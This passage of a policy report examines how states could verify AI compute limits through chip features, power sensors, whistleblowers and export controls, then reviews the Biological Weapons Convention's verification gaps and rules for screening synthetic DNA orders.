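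The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. A government may also distrust security features that a rival's companies designed or that a rival could have altered in the factory.

Separate devices would avoid some of this problem, because both sides could examine them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The taps would compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing through them. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a particular fingerprint, and a secure facility would check it for violations. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect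 a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Research on power sensors is further along. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the current's patterns while the chip was idle or answering requests, then raised an alarm when the current departed from them. In the test recordings, the program detected all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

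That is a promising result for a single chip and a very small model. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could try to reduce that number by combining the signals from many chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recording was incomplete or corrupted, the program could miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong.

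Inspectors could also ask a developer to save its work at intervals during training. They could then repeat a sample of the steps on a secure computer and compare the results. If the declared work was genuine but accounted for only half the computing the chips had done, the inspectors would know to ask about the rest. Researchers have not yet solved all the technical problems with this method.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification: features inside chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each have a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 66%.

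But extra layers of verification help only if they cover every way to cheat. If a violator has a 90% chance of being caught misusing declared chips and a 20% chance of being caught using a hidden data centre, it will choose the hidden data centre. Verification is in this respect a weakest-link good, so more research on sensors would do little for an agreement whose weakness is undeclared sites.

The technical methods also suit some agreements better than others. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months. The 2025 draft treaty would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which would be far harder and would intrude on many more people.

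### People who know

Using whistleblowers and interviews to check compliance requires no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives 10–30% of the penalties it collects to people who report violations, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for reporting secret AI projects, with offers of asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

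The more people who know about a project, the harder it is to keep secret. If 100 people know and each has a 2% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87%, assuming they decide independently. With ten people it is 18%. The 2% is illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate for a project whose staff are loyal or afraid. If AI systems take over most of the work, secret projects will need fewer people, and relying on insiders to report them will become less effective.

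Scher focuses on how to verify restrictions on research, such as those in the 2025 draft, and lists 28 measures. Whistleblowing, interviews, traditional intelligence and signed statements from employees could start almost at once. For known AI companies, he prefers automated checks, such as a program that scans the company's code and reports only whether it contains forbidden work. Companies already use similar programs to find bugs, but nobody has shown that such a program could satisfy a foreign government.

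The number of people to watch may be manageable, since Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable AI. He also guesses that criminal penalties would reduce forbidden research to 1–10% of its earlier level, even with imperfect enforcement, because most companies and investors obey the law.

The small experiments behind many new methods would escape detection. But some of the most important methods give quite different results in small and large training runs, so researchers have to test them at a scale that is easier to notice. Inspectors could also examine the code for every large training run on monitored chips and reject unfamiliar methods. A secret project that discovered a new method might then be unable to use it in the largest data centres.

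These measures would give governments considerable power over researchers, which Scher warns they could use for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Stationing inspectors inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978, is easier to justify than monitoring the private devices of thousands of scientists. A government that accepts chip inspections might reasonably refuse to let its citizens be monitored this way.

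### When compute stops being a good measure

A compute cap weakens as training methods improve. Better chips also fit the same computing power into smaller facilities. New techniques may let developers spread training over many sites or use consumer hardware that no proposal would track.

The 2025 draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, but the true rate may differ between abilities. The table shows how much the rate matters for an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, or about three years on 1,000 hidden H100s.

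| Yearly fall | Operations needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 weeks |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10²³ | 9 days |

Even at the slowest rate, a site that satellites would probably miss becomes a serious danger within three years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of verification. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would remain possible for longer, but would become more expensive as the number of potential violators grew.

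Proposals also differ on where to set the initial cap. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a size above which training runs would be banned, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, that thousandfold difference amounts to about six years of progress. A lower cap would remain effective for longer as training methods improve, but inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters from the beginning.

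Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can keep a particular AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification can ensure that governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Limits on chip production and on research could give governments more time to prepare. The defences would probably help more against misuse, such as cyberattacks, than against unaligned AI.

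### Chip export controls

A government can also restrict a rival's compute without its consent. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries, especially South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, estimates that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

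On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or certain other countries. The limit is the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the United States thinks buyers there may pass them on.

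The rule requires some of the checks and reports that an international agreement would need. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. American companies can receive chips in the five countries without a licence, but must file monthly reports. An international body could build on such records, although China would have little reason to trust data that only the United States had collected.

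Enforcement is uncertain. Singh reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that four Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia chips that the United States bars China from buying. If smuggling or rental on that scale is possible despite the controls, tracking chips under a treaty would also be difficult unless the countries where the chips ended up cooperated.

The United States could offer to relax its export controls in exchange for verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that good verification could replace bans on sales to whole countries, because American companies could sell chips to China if inspectors could confirm how the buyers used them. China would gain computing power, and other governments would know where more of its chips were. Baker and colleagues also propose using export controls to keep AI chips in countries that cooperate with an agreement.

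This leverage works only if signing would bring relief from the controls. If the United States promised to lift them in return for China's signature, China would gain chips as well as safety. If the controls stayed in place either way, signing would mean accepting limits on AI development while a rival kept better hardware. Such an agreement would also conflict with China's position that all countries have equal rights to develop AI.

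China might doubt that any relief would last. The new rule is provisional, and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that American officials will decide on licences case by case. The same rule repealed controls that the United States had announced in January 2025 but never enforced. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that export controls did not cover renting out computing power.

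The leverage may also shrink the longer the United States uses it. China has placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence, because it is trying to develop its own chips, according to Bessent in The Straits Times. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, though he had an interest in saying so. If they catch up, the offer of American chips will be a weaker incentive, and inspectors will lose the advantage of a supply chain that runs through a few companies outside China.

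The controls have not prevented all cooperation. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions only days after the United States announced the new rule. But that understanding involves no inspections, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept a compute cap under the same conditions. The United States could test this directly by offering specific chips in exchange for specific inspections, perhaps starting with one data centre in each country.

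## The ban on biological weapons and the difficulty of checking it

The production of biological weapons is harder to monitor than that of advanced AI chips, which are made in a handful of factories. Vaccine makers, universities and even breweries own equipment that could grow a weapon, and a few drops of culture can become many litres within days. Governments banned biological weapons half a century ago despite this difficulty, and their experience shows how much a ban can achieve when nobody checks compliance.

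### What the treaty forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975, and almost every country now belongs to it. Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, or any weapon designed to spread them. Other articles require members to destroy what they already had and forbid them from helping anyone else obtain such weapons. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans their use in war.

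The BWC has no list of forbidden organisms, because the ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This approach has kept the ban from going out of date. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs talks on strengthening the treaty, mentioned reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature. If anyone made such a virus as a weapon, Article I would already forbid it.

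But an inspector can't see the purpose of research, because a scientist who makes a virus more dangerous to prepare a defence does much the same work as one who means to release it. Fluegel (2025) explained in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that, largely for this reason, some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

Under Article X, members also promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. Many poorer countries see this as what they get in return for joining, and it has complicated every attempt to add inspections.

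### What the treaty relies on instead of inspectors

Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory. It doesn't specify what the national law must contain, so one country may license and inspect its laboratories while another has only a general criminal offence. Since the late 1980s, members have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. In practice the reports are voluntary, many governments send none, and no one checks the ones that arrive.

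A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. No country did so until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of helping Ukraine develop biological weapons. Russia cited a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry meant to stop dangerous pathogens and knowledge from spreading. The UN had seen no sign of a weapons programme, according to Global Issues' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022). A UN official also told the Council that the treaty gives no guidance on what kind of investigation the Council may start, and that members had never agreed on a procedure.

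Russia asked for a commission made up of all the Council's members. Only Russia and China voted for it, the Kyiv Post reported, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The Council had good reason to reject this complaint, but a well-founded complaint against any of the five permanent members, or a close ally of one, could fail in the same way.

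The UN Secretary-General can investigate without the Security Council's approval. Since 1987 any UN member has been able to report a suspected chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can send experts to collect samples and interview witnesses. In 2013 such a team confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin in Syria. No team has investigated a biological attack under this mechanism. It covers only alleged use, so the experts can't investigate a secret laboratory unless someone alleges that its weapons have been used. They also need the cooperation of whoever controls the site.

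In October 2026 Russia and 17 other states called for a review of the mechanism's rules. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, lists China, Iran and Kazakhstan among the signatories. The call repeats one made a year earlier in the Russian Federation's *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025), and Algeria is the only new signatory. The 2025 statement pointed out that the General Assembly had endorsed the guidelines in 1990 and that the only changes since then, made in 2007, were to a few points in the technical appendices.

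A review of the mechanism's rules could be useful because genetic sequencing has transformed the study of outbreaks since 1990. But if a review gave an accused government more say over how an investigation starts or who carries it out, the mechanism would lose its main advantage over the Security Council. France fully supported the mechanism in a debate recorded by the United Nations (2023) and drew attention to its independence. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) has denied wanting to weaken that independence. It also wants a separate body to investigate alleged violations of the BWC, and argues that this body and the mechanism would complement each other.

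### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union agreed to be one of the treaty's three official keepers, along with the United States and Britain. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company but secretly developed biological weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest in history. By the late 1980s it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet military also kept tonnes of smallpox. The same government had supplied much of the vaccine for the campaign that eradicated the disease. Eradication made the virus a more effective weapon because people stopped vaccinating.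 Some of Alibek's figures rest largely on his word, but historians agree that the programme was enormous.

Other governments learned about the Soviet programme through an accident and a defector. After anthrax escaped from the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States asked for an explanation under the treaty's consultation provision. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and none could check on site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme.

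American and British officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had time to prepare and kept some rooms closed, but the visitors still saw test chambers and production equipment that seemed unsuited to civilian work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. In 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a map of the Sverdlovsk outbreak showing that most victims were in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit more sites, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped.

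So the Soviet Union was able to violate the treaty on an industrial scale for nearly twenty years. Other governments suspected violations but had no way to prove them, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council.

It is less certain that inspections would have stopped the programme. The 1991 visits suggest that even limited access can reveal a lot about a large programme. Inspections were also revealing in Iraq, where UN inspectors found in the 1990s that the government had imported tonnes more of the nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But those inspectors had far-reaching powers over a country that had just lost a war, and no government would accept such powers voluntarily.

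Inspections might also have weakened the Soviet motive for cheating. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors assumed it had hidden the programme. If Soviet leaders did believe this, the two countries were in something like an assurance game, and evidence that the American programme had ended might have changed the Soviet decision. If the Soviet military wanted the weapons regardless, such evidence would have made no difference.

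### Why few states have biological weapons

Biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention since 2006, gives the treaty a major part of the credit in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). That is hard to prove, because most states might have done without these weapons anyway. The United States gave them up before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and thought it gained little from biological ones.

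Commanders have particular reasons to avoid a contagious weapon. It takes days to make anyone ill, so it can't stop an advancing army. Nobody can predict how far it will spread, and it may infect the attacker's own soldiers, civilians and allies. A government could vaccinate its people first, but doing so would alert other countries, and the pathogen could change until the vaccine no longer worked. Anthrax is easier to aim because it hardly spreads from person to person.

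These reasons have not convinced every government. The Soviet military prepared smallpox and plague for an all-out war with a distant enemy, in which it may have cared little about the aftermath. A government facing defeat might reason the same way. If scientists learned to engineer a virus that spared people with a particular vaccine, a contagious weapon would become easier to control and therefore more attractive.

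However much credit the treaty deserves, it makes a biological weapons programme harder to run. Several countries openly possess nuclear weapons, but none claims a right to biological ones. A government that wants them has to hide the work and trust everyone involved to keep quiet. Pasechnik's defection shows that a single insider can expose such a programme. Still, the treaty has not made every government comply. In recent years the United States has publicly accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, and both deny it.

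### The inspection protocol

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, members tried to add the inspections the treaty lacked. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a legally binding protocol, and the final draft was about 200 pages long. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant sites every year, including high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and defence programmes. A new international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random, asked about unclear declarations and investigated suspected violations at a member's request.

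In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that it would not accept the text even with changes. Later that year it asked the other members to end the negotiations. American negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a country could make a weapon in a small building that it never declared. A secret Pentagon project supports this point. Its staff bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small plant that could make a harmless substitute for anthrax, to find out whether anyone would notice.

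Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect inspections would force a violator to keep weapons work out of its best-equipped laboratories or risk a visit from inspectors. The Soviet Union had hidden much of its programme inside institutes with plausible civilian work, the kind of site a government would have had to declare under the protocol.

The United States also feared that foreign visitors would learn its secrets, and it had the most to lose because its biotechnology industry and defence programme were the largest in the world. Supporters pointed out that the draft let a host cover equipment and restrict sampling, and that chemical companies had accepted similar inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a few stolen cells can contain everything a competitor needs to copy a valuable strain, whereas the secret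 of a chemical process is usually harder to steal.

A third American objection was that the protocol might weaken export controls, because some members wanted the right to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment. European governments had similar controls but were willing to accept the draft.

Addressing either of the first two objections would have made the other worse, because inspections that detect more also reveal more secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in other arms control negotiations. The United States was probably right that the protocol could not have given much confidence that a country had no weapons. But the realistic alternative was no inspections, and members have had none in the 25 years since.

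### Why a good test can still mislead

Violators are rare, which creates a problem for any verification system, however honestly run and well equipped. Suppose the world has 10,000 legitimate biological sites and 5 that secretly make weapons. A test flags 80% of the violators and wrongly flags only 2% of the innocent sites. These numbers are illustrative, but most real tests are unlikely to be this accurate.

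The test gives 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 false alarms and 5 × 0.8 = 4 true ones, and it misses one violator. The chance that a flagged site is really a violator is therefore

4 / (4 + 200) ≈ 2%.

The next table shows how far inspectors could improve on this.

| Method | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at every site | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| One test at 500 legitimate high-risk sites and all 5 violators | 10 | 4 | 29% |
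| A second, independent test of the flagged sites | 4 | 3.2 | 44% |
| One test with a false-alarm rate of 0.04% | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Each improvement depends on conditions that may not hold. Concentrating on high-risk sites works only if the violators are among them, and a government hiding a weapons program would try to put it elsewhere. A second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If an innocent laboratory raised an alarm because it had large growing tanks and military funding, it will still have both when the second team arrives. A false-alarm rate of 0.04% would mean wrongly flagging one innocent site in 2,500.

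The test is still useful for deciding where to look next, because a flagged site has a 1 in 51 chance of being a violator, compared with about 1 in 2,000 for any given site before the test. Those odds are far too weak to support a public accusation. The follow-up visits would be manageable, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have carried out about 240 visits to industrial sites in a normal year. If inspectors chose sites at random instead, 100 visits a year would give any one violator only about a 10% chance of being visited within ten years.

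Inspections may not show whether a country is complying with the ban. Inspectors of chemical weapons can look for large stocks, but a biological programme can destroy its stocks, keep a few frozen vials and grow more within weeks. Contagious weapons, the kind most likely to cause a pandemic, may be the hardest to find, because they multiply in their victims and an attacker needs only a small amount.

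### Trump's proposal for AI-assisted verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American reluctance. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He thought the speech had created a political opening, whatever the proposal's technical merits, and urged other members to respond quickly, before the administration lost interest.

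The US government published no plan with the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by an analyst who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, describes what followed. On 15 December 2025 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it with AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how the United States would make sure such a system worked and people trusted it, the speakers avoided the question.

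Some of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible. AI could compare thousands of scientific papers, purchases and satellite images with what a government has declared, and find contradictions that a small staff would miss. It could also help poorer countries prepare their yearly reports. But false alarms are as much a problem for software as for human inspectors. A program that searched a million scientific papers with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20,000.

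It would also be hard to measure how well the AI system worked. Developers test a fraud detector on thousands of known frauds, but historians know of only a few secret biological weapons programmes, most of them decades old. Those are too few to show that a system catches, say, 80% of violators.

Members would then have to trust the system's builders. Few people in China would believe an American program's finding against a Chinese laboratory, especially if the finding relied on secret data or came without an explanation. The system would be more credible if members built it together and agreed on its data. Inspectors would still have to visit the flagged sites, so AI could make inspections more efficient but could not replace an agreement to allow them.

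### The Working Group

In 2022, before Trump's speech, members had begun another attempt to strengthen the treaty by setting up a Working Group to recommend measures on seven subjects, including verification, scientific advice, national laws and help for poorer countries. The mandate in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) also requires the measures to support research and economic development. Meyer hoped to finish in December 2025, but the group ran out of time. The members' annual meeting that followed lasted only one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

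The group met again from 17 to 21 August 2026. CBW Events reports that by the end delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks. The negotiations are further from success than this figure suggests, because agreement on each part is provisional. If the group fails to adopt the whole report, no government has to honour any of it. Decisions also need consensus, so a single member can hold up the rest. On the first day of the session, several delegations objected to passages they had already accepted in private. Meyer adjourned early and told them to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

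The remaining disputes resemble those of 2001. The United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification, less than a year after Trump had promised to lead on enforcement. India wanted any verification to treat all members equally. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (NTI, 2026) described deep disagreement over transfers of biological materials and technology. Some governments want better access for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could help someone make a weapon.

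Delegations also disagreed about how to fund cooperation. Most that spoke wanted to let donors that are not treaty members, such as the European Union, contribute to a planned trust fund for poorer countries. The United States objected, although the Netherlands had already warned that it would probably not contribute on its own if the EU could not.

The draft would create two permanent bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. It would also set up a group to work out possible verification measures, including legally binding ones. This would be real progress for a treaty that has had almost no institutions, but even if the draft were adopted in full, governments would still have to negotiate inspections and then persuade their parliaments to accept them.

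The Working Group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The group's recommendations would go to the treaty's next review conference in 2027, and the following one is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about reaching agreement but warned that the whole process could collapse without it.

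If the December session fails, many governments may refuse to pay for another four years of talks. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. Working through it could lead to better investigations of attacks, and would avoid the quarrel over sharing technology, because the protocol has no equivalent of Article X. But the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would provide no way to check on a secret programme before an attack.

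### Which pandemics the treaty can prevent

The BWC is an agreement between states, and its influence on an engineered pandemic depends on who starts it.

| Source of the pandemic | What the treaty does | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A state that attacks with a contagious weapon | Makes the weapon illegal and its discovery costly | No inspections, and a veto in the Security Council |
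| An accident in a secret weapons programme | Forbids the programme | The same gaps |
| An accident in legal research | Asks for reports on some laboratories | No safety standards |
| A terrorist group | Requires national laws against its activities | No minimum standard for those laws |
| A scientist with legal access to pathogens | Requires national laws against misuse | No rules on vetting or supervising staff |

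The treaty is strongest against state programmes. These deserve attention even though most governments have little use for a contagious weapon, because a state can employ thousands of scientists for decades. A weapons programme also risks accidents, as the Sverdlovsk leak showed. Inspections would help somewhat, mainly by making a large programme harder to hide, but they would do little to reveal a small team working with a few vials.

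Inspections would do even less about an individual who misuses a legal laboratory. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though a later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an international inspector could have visited the laboratory the month before the attacks and correctly reported that the United States was complying with the treaty.

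The treaty barely covers accidents in legal research. A laboratory that modifies a virus for peaceful reasons breaks none of its rules, however poor the laboratory's precautions. If the virus escaped, neither of the UN's procedures would apply, because the Secretary-General investigates alleged attacks and the Security Council considers complaints that a member has broken the treaty. 80,000 Hours guessed that accidents are more likely than deliberate releases, so this is a large gap, and a better inspection system would not close it.

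The treaty could do more about terrorists and careless or malicious insiders if members agreed on what the laws required by Article IV must contain. They could set minimum rules for licensing laboratories, vetting staff and securing dangerous pathogens, and help poorer countries apply them. Governments would find these rules easier to accept than foreign inspections, because their own officials would do the checking. Applying the rules would also be closer to a true weakest-link problem, in which most governments want to succeed and some need help.

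## Common rules for DNA suppliers and dangerous research

Governments can't use a treaty to monitor every scientist, but someone who wants to engineer a virus usually has to buy DNA. Specialist companies synthesize it to a customer's design and ship it to laboratories around the world. Rules for these companies can therefore constrain the individuals and small groups that the Biological Weapons Convention leaves to national law.

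Joshua Monrad and his co-authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. In IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), they say they compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt the making of a dangerous pathogen. None looked as promising to them, because nearly every route to an engineered pathogen depends on synthetic DNA and each order shows who the buyer is and what DNA they want.

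### How suppliers check orders

Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, described how suppliers usually screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before they decide whether to make the DNA. A thorough supplier also checks customers whose orders look harmless, reports suspicions it can't resolve, and keeps records so that investigators can trace a product later.

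Very few customers are dangerous, so most alarms will be false, as they would be in laboratory inspections. A match is a reason to ask questions, which most scientists can answer easily. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, Wittmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-designed sequences had exposed a weakness in screening software, and researchers and four suppliers worked together to fix it before publication.

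### Why careful suppliers lose business

Having a human reviewer check one customer costs $14.04, according to a study that IFP cites. A typical order for a gene-length piece of DNA costs $70 to $210, so the check adds 7–20% to a new customer's first order. A competitor that skips the check can charge less, deliver sooner and accept orders that a careful company turns away.

A supplier that screens orders less carefully than its competitors makes their screening less useful, since a customer refused by one supplier can try another. The less careful supplier takes little risk, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and without good records, investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. Suppliers are therefore tempted to free ride on one another's screening.

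If every supplier has to screen, none can gain a price advantage by skipping it, which is why many of the companies want regulation. Gammack calls the present arrangement largely an honour system and wants Congress to replace it with enforceable rules. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former officials asked for the same thing in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

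Cheaper checks would also reduce the temptation to skip them. In the study that IFP cites, AI assistance cut the cost per customer to $1.18, or about 0.6–1.7% of a typical order, and was at least as accurate as the human reviewer. But suppliers would still lose money whenever they refused an order, so low costs alone would not make all of them screen.

IFP also reports a British estimate that mandatory screening would bring the UK £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, and a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of £210 million. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) expected a broadly similar ratio in the United States. In any such estimate, the costs are much easier to measure than the benefits, which depend heavily on guesses about how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent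 one.

### Which rules are binding

The oldest common rules come from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009. Members follow a shared protocol for checking orders and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but it has no power over companies that don't join.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included screening in ISO 20688-2, a 2024 standard for makers of synthetic genes. A company can adopt the standard without joining the consortium, and buyers or governments can require it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, helps suppliers put such rules into practice. It offers free screening software and is working with others on a minimum standard for checking customers, but like ISO, it has no power to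 compel anyone.

The table lists these efforts alongside government rules. Its percentages are shares of the roughly 200 companies that IFP counted as makers of gene-length DNA, not shares of sales.

| Rule | Binding? | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol | No | Member companies, with about 80% of capacity by the consortium's estimate |
| ISO 20688-2 | No, unless a buyer or government requires it | Any supplier that adopts it |
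| IBBIS software and draft standards | No | Any supplier that uses them |
| US policy of November 2026 | Yes, as a condition of federal funding | Federally funded scientists and their suppliers (25% of suppliers are American) |
| EU Biotech Act | Not yet: proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers in the EU market (11% of suppliers are in the EU) |
| UK guidance | No | British suppliers and users |
| Chinese practice | Leading suppliers act voluntarily | 33% of suppliers are Chinese |

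The American policy is the most demanding of these. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration made screening a condition of research funding, but suppliers could simply declare that they complied. Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026.

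NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

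Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work on time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but pointed out that it applies only to federally funded researchers. He hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers.

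Many suppliers will probably screen all orders, because running two systems is awkward. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen, and a later president could withdraw the policy. A bill before the Senate would instead require every supplier to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the combined bill early in the next session.

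The European Commission announced its proposed Biotech Act in December 2025 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *EC Releases Proposed Biotech Act*). The text, published by the Council of the EU, gives "divergent or absent national rules" on screening as a reason for a common rule. An EU regulation would bind suppliers in every member country regardless of who funded the research, so the European rule could be broader than the American one. The European rule was still a proposal in August 2026, according to CFG's *Emerging biotech atlas part two*.

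Britain has published voluntary guidance for companies. In July 2026 the UK government promised in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) to decide within a year whether to make the guidance legally binding. Ministers have considered amending existing law to require screening, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. New Zealand has introduced legislation.

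China matters more than any of these except the United States, because a third of the suppliers are there. It has had a general biosecurity law since 2021. IFP says leading Chinese companies have taken significant voluntary steps on screening, and some belong to the consortium.

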